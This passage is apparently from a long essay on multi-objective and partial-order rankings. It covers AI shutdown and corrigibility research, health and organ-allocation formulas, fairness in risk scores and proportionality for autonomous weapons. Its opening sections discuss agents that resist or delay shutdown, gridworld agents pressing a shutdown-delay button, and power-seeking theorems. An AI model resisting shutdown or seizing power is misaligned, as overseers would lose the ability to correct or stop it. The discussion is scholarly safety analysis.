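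*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar design by a different argument. A corrigible agent cooperates when its operators try to correct it or shut it down. The paper gives a theorem that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of a standard set of criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of problems. The paper therefore uses several rewards and ranks those for safety above the one for the task.

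Lexical rules often give absurd results when there is any risk. As Benavoli and colleagues point out, a machine that gave lexical priority to not killing anyone might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear and its consequences are manageable. For example, an aircraft can safely switch off its autopilot if a qualified pilot is on board.

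This is a good reason to choose shutdown for lexical priority, but the problem of risk remains. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a loose cable will stop the shutdown instruction from reaching the machine. If the machine ranks its options by the probability of obeying, it should check the cable again before doing anything for a patient, and then look for the next possible fault. To prevent this, the designers would have to tell it to ignore very small probabilities, which brings back a threshold lexical priority was supposed to avoid. Benavoli and colleagues leave the implementation to future work.

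### No preference about how long to run

Thornley, who proposed the rule against money pumps, has suggested using incomplete preferences to make agents accept shutdown. He starts from a theorem about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. As Thorstad (2026) summarises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem is that, under six assumptions, such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

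Thornley proposes removing the agent's preferences between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of different lengths. The agent can still prefer a five-step trajectory with two coins to a five-step trajectory with one, but it has no preference between either of them and a two-step trajectory. By the small-improvement test, trajectories of different lengths are therefore incomparable rather than equally good.

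Thornley and colleagues have trained agents to behave like this in gridworlds, most recently in work led by Carissa Cullen. These are small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. Some squares contain a button that delays shutdown.

- Neutrality: how evenly the agent divides its choices between the available lengths. With two lengths, the score is 1 if it chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
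- Usefulness: the number of coins it collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length.

The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness is not what people want from a machine. Suppose the best short run collects one coin and the best long run collects two. An agent that alternates between them collects 1.5 coins on average and still scores 100% for usefulness, although it could have collected two every time. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the agent would still choose the short run half the time. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to prison for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money. That person ignores that not paying makes prison more likely, just as the agent ignores that the button affects how many coins it can collect.

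Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Its importance depends on how often a machine can influence how long it runs while doing its job. A system that answers one question at a time would rarely lose anything, but one that manages a ten-year vaccination programme could lose a great deal.

Neutrality also doesn't guarantee obedience. A perfectly neutral agent in the two-length gridworld delays its shutdown half the time. It needs a further reason to leave the button alone, such as getting fewer coins at either run length if it interferes. An agent that follows the rule against money pumps may act as if it preferred a long run once it has picked one.

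Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that the remedy is necessary. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. As in the off-switch game, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be harmful, so it could make the agent prefer to stop. One of the six assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button. After a request, an agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would care whether it had interfered. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, who prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it but drops it when told to.

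Thornley answers that it would be hard to train such an aversion to interference, or to make agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly aligned and still stop when someone warns it of a catastrophe. This is plausible if the agent understands the warning and cares at least somewhat about the people giving it. But those conditions are least certain to hold in the cases a shutdown button is meant for, as Carey's example of a sign error illustrates.

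### Power-seeking without maximising

Theorems on power-seeking are meant to show that most objectives lead to the same kind of behaviour. Thorstad examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about an agent in a situation its training did not cover. The agent can shut down or move to other states, including "recurrent" ones that it can keep returning to.

1. Take any reward function under which shutting down is best.
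2. Swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for one of the recurrent states.
3. If the agent cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, shutting down is no longer best under the new function.
4. The agent never visited either state in training, so both functions fit its training equally well.

With nine recurrent states, each reward function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that do not. If all these reward functions are equally likely, the agent has at most a 10% chance of favouring shutdown.

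Thorstad rejects this last assumption. Suppose a system has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then meets an unattended albino snake. The assumption implies that the system is no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake. But real systems learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and usually apply them to new cases.

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward. Suppose an agent instead has a set of ten functions, one favouring shutdown and the other nine each favouring a different recurrent state. Under the unanimity rule, none of the ten options beats another, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses between options it cannot rank.

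- If it picks at random, it shuts down one time in ten, which is no better than the theorem's limit for maximisers.
- If it does what its operators ask whenever it cannot rank its options, it shuts down on request.
- If it averages the functions, it has a single objective again and is a maximiser.

Incomplete preferences give no protection when all the functions agree. Suppose taking control of the city's budget would let the hospital system raise length, quality and fairness by five points each. The total rises by five points under every weighting, so a system with the committee's range of weightings would favour taking control as clearly as a system with only one.

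This is a problem for the pluralistic conjecture. Eckersley made an exception for people who threaten a wide range of objectives. But if power is useful for almost any goal, then anyone who has power or could take it away may be such a threat. The exception could then cover most of the cases the conjecture was meant to rule out.

### Which parts of the conjectures have support?

The best-supported part of the totalitarian conjecture is that certainty removes a reason to defer. In the signalling game, a machine that is certain of its estimate never gains by consulting a fallible person. But declining to consult people is much less extreme than disabling them. For example, if a system schedules operations without asking, the hospital can still replace it.

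An agent that is certain of its objective also need not resist shutdown, since it can be certain of a ranking that gives lexical priority to shutdown instructions. Eckersley could reply that he excluded carefully designed objectives like this one, but then the content of the objective matters more than the agent's certainty about it. Thorstad makes the related point about instrumental convergence that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. We therefore cannot predict what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and their weights.

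The pluralistic conjecture has less support. In these models, a machine that maximises expected utility has a positive reason to defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain. Yet Carey's faulty machine was uncertain about its objective and still ignored the order to stop. Deference works only if the machine is uncertain about the right things, learns from what people tell it, and estimates their error rate well. A designer who needs a machine to stop on command should therefore build that command in directly and treat uncertainty about the objective as an additional safeguard.

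## What follows for decision support in medicine and government?

Many public bodies already use formulas that combine several goals into one number, though few run machines that might resist a shutdown. An AI system that supports their decisions would inherit those formulas and the disputes about them.

### Prices for health and life

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) multiplies each year of life by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Suppose a patient would live four years at quality 0.5 with the usual treatment and five years at quality 0.8 with a new drug. The drug raises the patient's total from 2 QALYs to 4. If it costs £66,000 more, each extra QALY costs £33,000.

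The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, long compared this cost with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, which would move the drug from above the range to inside it. NICE usually recommends treatments that cost less than the range, weighs other considerations for those within it, and wants a stronger case for those above it. This resembles the hospital committee's range of weightings, where the answer is clear at both ends but not in the middle.

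In the United States, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. A common objection to QALYs is that an extra year of life for someone whose disability puts their quality score at 0.5 counts half as much as a year for someone in full health.

American regulators instead use the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation used that value for 2024. A road safety rule that cost $500 million and prevented 30 deaths would have benefits of $411 million, so it would fail a cost-benefit test.

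A partial order would replace the single value with a range. If any value from $10 million to $17 million is defensible, the road rule's benefits are worth between $300 million and $510 million. Its cost lies between those two figures, so the department can't rank the rule against doing nothing. A rule that prevented 60 deaths at the same cost would be better than doing nothing at every value in the range.

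Reporting an uncertain estimate as a range is different from leaving it out. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency gave the costs of a rule on gas turbines in dollars but not the health benefits of cleaner air, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. Readers can easily treat an unpriced benefit as no benefit, which favours weaker rules. A range would have shown the uncertainty without encouraging that mistake.

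### Livers

Organ allocation is a better test, because every rule decides who gets a chance to live. In the liver study that Wang uses as an example, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, replayed American waiting lists and donations from 2010 and 2011 under seven families of rules. They ran 20 simulations of each configuration. One family ranks most patients by

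score = MELD − λ × distance,

where MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) measures how urgently a patient needs a liver, and λ sets how much distance counts.

Suppose one patient has a MELD of 35 and is 400 miles from the donor hospital, and another has a MELD of 30 and is 50 miles away. When λ, the number of points subtracted per mile, is 0.01, their scores are 31 and 29.5, so the sicker patient comes first. When λ is 0.02, their scores are 27 and 29, so the nearer patient comes first.

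The researchers identified the dominated configurations but did not choose λ. Policymakers can reject those configurations without deciding how many miles a life is worth.

Policymakers then had to choose among the remaining policies. In February 2020, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national rules, introduced "acuity circles" (Wood, Kernodle and colleagues, *Heterogeneous Circles for Liver Allocation*, 2021). This system uses three circles of fixed size around each donor hospital. Critics objected that fixed circles ignore population density, coasts and borders. Bertsimas and colleagues had simulated both fixed circles and circles that grow until they contain enough patients. The growing circles would have answered the complaint about density. Removing dominated policies had shortened the list, but it did not settle which of these two kinds of rule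 policymakers should prefer.

### Lungs

Since March 2023, the OPTN has used a single composite score to handle the trade-off for lungs. Each patient on the waiting list gets a score for each available organ, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The OPTN's lung committee chose the score's components and their weights (OPTN, 2021). The table shows those weights and the ones that replaced them in 2026.

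| Component | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biological difficulty of finding a match | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient is under 18 | 20% | 18.9% |
| Patient once donated an organ | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency (mainly distance) | 10% | 15% |

One of the committee's several sources of advice was an analysis of past matches, which estimated that the old rules implicitly gave proximity a weight of 81%. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explains that this figure compares a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more realistic distances, the weight would be far lower. A weight therefore means little unless we know the range of the scale it applies to.

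The OPTN also asked volunteers which of two components mattered more, and by how much. It received 196 responses, 44% of them from transplant hospital staff and 31% from patients, and participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. Staff of the organizations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Opinions also varied so much within groups that many comparisons averaged out to a moderate preference or a tie. These averages don't show whether people thought two components mattered equally or held opposite extreme views. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

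Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, then estimated the effects of different weights. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, simulated each set 20 times, and trained simple models to predict the outcomes. The committee could then see which weights were predicted to lead to the fewest deaths for a given limit on transport, and debate those outcomes instead of the percentages used as weights.

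As the weight on placement efficiency fell, lungs travelled farther and fewer patients died waiting. Lowering the weight below about 10% increased travel but prevented few additional deaths, and the committee chose 10%. It also set the weight on priority for children at 20%, after the analysis showed that keeping their high level of access required 15% to 20%.

The lung committee therefore explored the trade-offs much as the liver researchers did, but it had to settle on one set of weights. Although the curve flattened, somebody still had to judge that longer journeys would prevent too few deaths to justify the extra transport.

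The policy seems to have worked well at first. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found more transplants and lower mortality among waiting patients. Papalexopoulos and colleagues projected 62 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, and independent simulations projected 87.

### A change of five percentage points

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, linked the score to a rise in lungs going to patients out of sequence. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that the OPTN's board responded by raising the weight on placement efficiency to 15% and cutting the other weights in proportion. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, says the change took effect in May 2026 despite unanimous opposition from the experts on the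 lung committee.

A small change of this kind can reverse the order of two patients. The example below uses invented scores out of 100 and leaves out a further change to how the OPTN scores distance.

| Patient | Other components | Placement efficiency | Total at 10% | Total at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 50 | 20 | 47.0 | 45.5 |
| Nearby | 44 | 70 | 46.6 | 47.9 |

The proportional cut also affected groups unrelated to the original problem. In a public comment to HRSA, Neeraj Sinha recalled that transplants for patients with blood type O had fallen unexpectedly after March 2023, and that the OPTN had raised these patients' points to correct this. The new weights lowered those points again. Two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida argued that the change could also reduce offers to older patients with scarred lungs, and that hospitals could already decline offers from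 far away.

If the weight ranged from 10% to 15%, the distant and nearby patients would be incomparable. But a donated lung deteriorates quickly, so the OPTN would need another rule, such as offering it to the sicker patient. If that rule always picks one person, the system again produces a definite order for every organ. A partial order would then change how the OPTN justifies the offer more than it changes what happens at the hospital.

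Presenting options as incomparable could change more when a committee compares policies, because the committee has months to do so. On the simulated trade-off curve, a weight of 15% gives shorter journeys but more deaths than a weight of 10%, so neither dominates the other. A report that presented the two weights as incomparable would have made clear that the board was choosing between values, not just repairing a fault in the system.

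*A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a rule for individual patients that resembles a partial order. The rule is meant to get the greatest benefit from each liver, but it uses a predicted difference between patients only when confidence in that difference is high enough. It also forbids passing over someone close to death for a small or uncertain gain. Lin tested the rule only in simulations. The confidence requirement addresses uncertainty about outcomes, so it would not help if the benefits were known but still hard to compare.

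### Risk scores and fairness

Courts in some American states use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that one such score, COMPAS, wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups, and both claims could be true.

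| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |

In each group, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, and the label identifies 60% of those who will reoffend. But the label is wrong for 200 of the 500 people in group 1 who do not reoffend (40%), compared with 80 of 800 (10%) in group 2.

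Alexandra Chouldechova showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and t the share of reoffenders the label catches. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly marks is then

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the label is never wrong or never catches anyone.

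Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They required the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. They also required the average score to be the same in both groups among reoffenders (x) and among non-reoffenders (y).

1. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate.
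2. In group 1 this means 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and in group 2 it means 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2.
3. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the score must predict every case perfectly.

Eckersley cites these theorems as a sign that goods other than welfare also produce impossibility results. They do, but these theorems limit what an imperfect prediction can achieve, whereas Arrhenius's show that requirements on a ranking contradict one another. An official could rank risk scores by a weighted sum of their faults without contradiction. People disagree about the weights, which is a reason to consider a partial order, but the same reason already applied in the hospital example.

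Abstaining can also make a tool look fairer than the whole process is. Suppose the tool would have labelled 500 people in group 1 high risk, but gave no label to 417 of them, chosen at random. Among the people it still classified, the false alarm rate would fall to 10%, the same as in group 2. But a judge would have to decide the other 417 cases, and the fairness of the whole process would depend on those decisions.

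### Methods that leave options unranked

Decision analysts have long had methods that can treat two options as incomparable. The French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing one family of these methods, called ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In a simple version, one option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the total weight and is not too far behind on any other.

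Suppose the hospital plans are weighted 60/20/20 for length, quality and fairness, an option needs 60% of the weight, and a deficit of more than 30 points on any criterion is a veto.

- Central outranks Split. It is better on length and trails by only 5 points on quality and 15 on fairness.
- Split outranks Regional. It is better on length and trails by 15 and 25 points.
- Central does not outrank Regional, because it trails by 40 points on fairness. Regional does not outrank Central either, because it is better on only 40% of the weight.

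Central and Regional are therefore incomparable, and a large loss of fairness has blocked a plan that a weighted sum would choose. But the relation is not transitive, so it is not a partial order. This causes a problem when the committee shortlists the plans that no other plan outranks. Only Central qualifies, because Split outranks Regional and Central also outranks Renovation. If someone withdraws Split, Regional joins the shortlist, although neither Regional nor Central has changed.

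PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, avoids the first problem. It calculates how strongly each option beats the others on average, and how strongly the others beat it on average. Its first version ranks one option above another only if neither figure is worse and at least one is better. The resulting order is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. A second version subtracts the second average from the first to produce a complete ranking. But both averages depend on which other options are on the list, so adding or removing one can still change the order of two others.

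Neither method removes the need for judgement. The committee has to choose weights as before, and with ELECTRE it must also choose how much weight is enough and when a deficit becomes a veto.

### When the theories agree

A committee may not need any of this if every reasonable ranking favours the same option. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, argue that this could be true of some large decisions, even though the impossibility theorems are sound.

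Their most realistic example is investment in the education and wellbeing of girls in developing countries. Suppose it improves lives now and leads some women to have fewer children. On the total view, the loss of those good lives makes the outcome worse. But if the smaller population slows climate change enough to allow even more good lives later, total and average welfare both rise. The total view, the average view and most other plausible theories then favour the policy, so nobody has to choose between them or compare their scales.

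The example depends on its assumptions about births and climate. Arrhenius and colleagues also accept that a real set of climate policies may contain no option that every theory ranks first. Even when the theories agree on the best option, that may not be enough. A politician who must compromise on climate policy to pass a health bill needs to know how much worse the second-best option is, and the theories can disagree about that.

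The second argument from Arrhenius and colleagues is that policymakers will never face populations of unlimited size. They therefore propose principles that apply only up to a very large bound, such as 10<sup>80</sup> people, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. An agency could rank populations within the bound by total welfare, while the ranking could have gaps beyond it. The ranking would still be a partial order, but no agency would ever have to choose between the populations it leaves unranked.

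If the bound were smaller, say a trillion people, 40 billion people at welfare 100 would have more total welfare than any possible population at welfare 3. Some excellent population would then be better than every drab one, as the Quality condition requires. Yet total welfare would still rank 400 billion people at welfare 3 above 10 billion at welfare 100. Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept will probably find this hard to accept too.

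Eckersley, by contrast, thought that the same tensions already arise in small bureaucratic decisions, and that a chain of such decisions can easily have bad results. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that small decisions usually involve the population theorems. In organ allocation, for example, the number of patients is mostly fixed, and the dispute is about how much of one goal to give up for another.

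Agreement between theories has limited use there for a different reason. The liver study's method would probably have already removed any policy that every theory ranks below another policy. Reasonable people disagree about the remaining policies, so a committee cannot choose among them by appealing to agreement between theories.

### Shortlists and tired officials

Eckersley was particularly concerned about tools whose advice people do not question enough. He cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey on automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People also monitored automated systems less carefully when they had several tasks to do at once, as most officials do.

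A single recommendation from a machine is risky because an official may accept it without noticing the trade-off behind it. A shortlist makes that trade-off visible but takes time to consider, and an official with fifty cases left may pick the first option or the one that is easiest to defend. The agency could then be trading its goals against each other at a rate that no committee has discussed and that varies with how tired its staff are.

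Experiments on tools that show several possible answers have had mixed results. In a 2024 randomized trial, Jesse Cresswell and colleagues had people classify items with help from a model. People who saw longer lists of possible answers when the model's predictions were less certain were more accurate than people who saw fixed-length lists with the same overall reliability. In another 2024 experiment, Dongping Zhang and colleagues found that lists of answers were no better than a single suggestion for easy images, but helped with unfamiliar images when the lists were short.

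The researchers could count mistakes in these experiments because each task had a right answer. That method doesn't work when a committee chooses between incomparable plans, but an agency can still check whether its shortlists lead to considered choices. It could randomize the order of the options and see whether officials keep picking whichever is listed first, or give the same case to several officials and compare their reasons.

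## What follows for autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person activates it. Landmines meet this definition, as do some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target.

Eckersley put autonomous weapons first in his list of systems that should not have a complete ranking as their objective. These weapons would routinely make decisions about lives, and might have to trade off threats to friendly and enemy soldiers, friendly and enemy civilians, and soldiers who have surrendered. He added that creating them at all may be an extremely bad idea.

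The law forbids attacks aimed at civilians, or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whatever the military gain. Under a weighted sum that subtracted 100 points for each such death, an attack that killed one of these people would be acceptable once the gain passed 100. A designer therefore needs the system to remove forbidden options before it ranks the rest. Trade-offs arise only over civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not aim at.

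As in organ allocation, the population theorems matter less here than Eckersley's argument suggests. The main argument against a complete ranking of strikes is that civilian harm is hard to compare with military advantage.

### Harm and advantage without a common unit

The principle of proportionality in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It applies to what the attacker could expect beforehand, not to what happened. The philosopher Maciek Zając (2023) divides the proportionality test into three steps.

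1. Estimate the civilian harm. This is mostly physics, and armies already use software for it. Zając would include indirect harm, such as the deaths of people who cannot call an ambulance because a strike on a bridge also cut off their electricity.
2. Estimate the military advantage. This depends on the wider plan. Destroying one tank may matter little, unless it blocks the road that a major offensive needs.
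3. Decide whether the harm is excessive.

The third step compares deaths, injuries and ruined homes with ground gained and enemy forces weakened, and the two sides have no common unit. Zając quotes the legal scholar Gary Solis, who writes that no matrix or formula resolves the dilemma. Zając thinks it would be a sign of insanity to say that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable but making eight homeless is not.

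As with the hospital plans, some options can be compared even without a common unit. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one truck is plainly excessive. The difficult cases cover a wide range between such extremes, and reasonable answers to them can differ by a factor of ten or more.

The exchange rate is inexact even when both sides of the trade are lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against enemy civilians' lives at roughly one to one. But he adds that an act that kills 101 civilians while saving 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate. So by the small-improvement test, 100 civilian deaths are not exactly balanced by saving 100 soldiers, although Hurka may mean only that the rate is vague.

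### One strike under three objectives

Suppose a mortar crew in a town is shelling a platoon, and a weapon system can drop a bomb, fire a small missile or hold fire. To keep the example simple, only lives are at stake. The system scores each option by the number of soldiers it expects to save, minus the number of civilians it expects to kill times an exchange rate. At a rate of 2, one civilian death counts as much as two soldiers' lives. (All the numbers are invented.)

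| Option | Soldiers saved | Civilians killed | Score at rate 1 | Score at rate 2 | Score at rate 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 | −27 |
| Missile | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system fires the missile if its fixed exchange rate is 1 or 2, and holds fire if the rate is 8. In each case it outputs a single action, and an operator cannot see from that output that a different defensible rate would have reversed the decision.

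Suppose the designers regard all three rates as permissible and apply the unanimity rule. The missile beats the bomb at every rate, so the system rejects the bomb. The system cannot rank the missile against holding fire.

A distribution over rankings might assign the three rates probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The missile is then certain to be better than the bomb and has a 70% probability of being better than holding fire. A system that picks the option most likely to be best fires the missile, but one that maximises the expected score holds fire, because the missile's expected score is −0.4.

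Even that last result depends on the unit. The table measures scores in soldiers' lives. If we measure in civilian lives instead, we divide each score by its rate, and the missile scores 2, 0.5 and about −0.6. Its expected score is now about 0.76, so the system fires. The beliefs and the ranking at each rate have not changed, but the choice of unit has changed who dies. This is the same problem as comparing stakes across moral theories.

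### Can the laws of war be programmed?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks software could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks each lethal action before the weapon carries it out. The governor blocks any action that breaks a prohibition or that no order requires. If the action passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon and firing position that would do the least civilian harm, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great to justify hitting the target.

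Arkin argues mainly that a robot feels no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure, even if the enemy shoots first. Zając makes a similar point and adds that precise machines might avoid so much civilian harm that they would seldom need to weigh it.

Arkin used a table with grades of harm and advantage to weigh one against the other. Zając objects that such tables only shift the problem to defining the grades. A simpler table by the lawyer J. D. Wright, for example, grades both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, so commanders must debate the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

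In 2017, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord tried to automate the doctrine of double effect, which says that an agent may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not aim at the harm or use it as a means. They expressed the doctrine's conditions in formal logic, so that a program could try to prove that an action meets them. One condition is that the good effects outweigh the bad by some margin, which they calculated with a utility function. The doctrine can rule out an attack that kills civilians in order to frighten others, but it doesn't supply the exchange rate between good and bad effects that is needed to decide about the missile.

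Both proposals encode prohibitions much better than they encode trade-offs. They could still be valuable, because many of the worst crimes in war are deliberate killings of civilians or prisoners, which no reasonable trade-off would excuse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, doubts that machines can apply even the prohibitions to people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one raising it to fire. A white flag is also ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Legal protection from attack can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps that protection, but one who steals them to help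 the enemy loses it while the theft lasts.

These are recognition problems, which neither a partial nor an uncertain ordering would solve. A weapon with a flawless objective would still shoot a surrendering soldier it misclassified as an attacker.

The ICRC also argues that the law places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and that they cannot hand those judgements to a machine. Heather Roff, whose 2014 article Eckersley cites, was also concerned about weapons that would generate their own targets. Choosing targets means deciding what will help to win the war, so an army that delegated the choice would give up some control over strategy. Her argument applies most directly to the second step of the proportionality test.

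### Limits set in advance

Zając agrees that no software short of human intelligence can judge whether harm is excessive. But he thinks commanders can often make that judgement before they launch the weapon, and he suggests three ways to do so.

- Use the weapon only where there are no civilians, as in most fighting in the air and at sea.
- For a particular target, have a commander set the greatest civilian harm that the attack may cause. The weapon then only has to estimate the harm and compare it with that limit.
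- In conventional warfare, attach a "price tag" to each type of military equipment, stating how much civilian harm its destruction can justify.

The second method answers part of Eckersley's objection because a commander judges one target at one time, so nobody has to build a permanent exchange rate into the machine. The third method is much closer to a fixed rate, because it gives a tank that is blocking an offensive the same value as one that has broken down in a field, unless someone adjusts that value.

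The ICRC replies that circumstances change between activation and attack. A civilian bus may carry troops in the morning and commuters in the afternoon. The commander must therefore be sure that every strike the weapon could make while active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with tight restrictions on targets, area and duration.

Zając answers that a human pilot who is out of radio contact may also act on old instructions. This is true, but the pilot can see children getting off the bus and turn away without a new order. A weapon will turn away only if its designers foresaw that kind of case.

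Harm can also add up across strikes that each stay within their limit. Suppose a commander accepts up to two civilian deaths for each truck in a convoy of ten. The weapon could kill 20 civilians without exceeding any limit, even if 20 deaths would be excessive for the whole convoy. On the ICRC's reading, an attacker may assess the advantage of several strikes together only if they are suitably related, as when they destroy the radars of one air-defence system. To prevent harm from accumulating, a designer would need a limit for the whole mission as well as one for each strike.

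### Asking, waiting and drawing lots

Eckersley's strategies for unranked options include asking a supervisor and doing nothing. Both look unpromising in combat. A gun defending a ship against missiles may have only seconds to fire, and an enemy may jam the radio link between a drone and its operator.

However, decisions that must be made quickly do not always require moral judgement. According to the ICRC, armies now use most autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and a person can usually intervene. When a ship's gun shoots down a missile over open sea, the options are rarely incomparable. The gun can usually fire at once because every permissible ranking puts firing first.

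The mortar in the town is a harder case. If an operator takes two minutes to answer, more soldiers may die in the meantime. Zając suggests that a weapon with a poor connection could still send its estimate of civilian harm, which takes little data to transmit, and wait for a decision. The ICRC adds that an army cannot use speed as an excuse if it could have used a slower weapon. If another weapon would have left time to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require commanders to choose it.

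Holding fire is also a choice, and the soldiers who die as a result would have reason to object. It may still be the better default, because an army that kills a civilian owes the family a justification, and "we could not rank the options" is a weak one.

A random choice is harder to defend. If the system fires in proportion to the probabilities in the example, it launches the missile seven times in ten. Families in identical circumstances would then live or die by chance. This differs from tossing a coin for a scarce medical treatment, which gives each patient a fair chance, because patients who lose the toss die of a disease, whereas here the army kills the civilians. A draw also does not make an excessive strike lawful, and if the strike is justified, the commander has no reason to leave the soldiers' rescue to chance.

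### Attacking only when every ranking agrees

The law now resolves most doubt in favour of the attacker. On Zając's account, a commander may proceed unless the harm is clearly excessive. This rule forbids roughly the attacks that nearly every reasonable ranking rejects. The legal philosopher Adil Haque proposes a stricter ethical standard, under which soldiers should attack only if the attack is clearly proportionate. A machine following that standard would hold fire unless every permissible ranking favoured the attack.

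The choice between these defaults matters more than whether the objective has gaps. Haque notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of the attacks they want to launch, and the legal scholar Judith Gardam observes that imprecision in the rule helps the military rather than civilians. A partial order with a permissive default would decide every disputed case in the attacker's favor, while Haque's default would decide them in favor of civilians.

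In the example, Haque's rule forbids the missile because it fails at a rate of 8 soldiers' lives per civilian life. It would pass if the system could cut expected civilian deaths from 1 to 0.3, which would count as 2.4 soldiers' deaths, fewer than the three the attack would prevent. Commanders would therefore have a strong reason to wait for a street to clear or use a smaller warhead. But if neither were possible, the army would give up an attack that two of the three rankings favour, and expect to lose three soldiers.

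An enemy can also exploit the rule. A commander who knows that one family beside each mortar will prevent an attack has a reason to put families there. The present law has the same weakness, but under a stricter rule fewer civilians are enough to prevent an attack.

Someone must also choose which rankings are permissible. If the set includes the view that no military gain can justify killing a civilian, the rule forbids every attack that carries any risk to civilians. Autonomous weapons could still fight in empty deserts and at sea, and Zając thinks that would be enough to change naval and air warfare.

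In the example, an attack beats holding fire at every exchange rate from 1 to 8 exactly when it does so at 8. Haque's rule therefore permits the same attacks as a single, very cautious rate of 8. The two differ only when several attacks pass the test, because the partial order may leave those attacks unranked while the single rate selects one. Designers of a cautious weapon could get most of the partial order's protection from an ordinary objective function, provided they chose the rate for its caution and did not claim that it was correct.

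However, holding fire is not always cautious. Suppose a rocket is about to kill 20 civilians in a city, and debris from intercepting it would kill one. Rankings that count all civilians equally favour interception, whatever they imply about soldiers. But the rule would block interception if the system included a ranking on which killing one person is worse than letting 20 die. The rule works well for defence only if the designers exclude that ranking or choose a different default.

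### The law in December 2026

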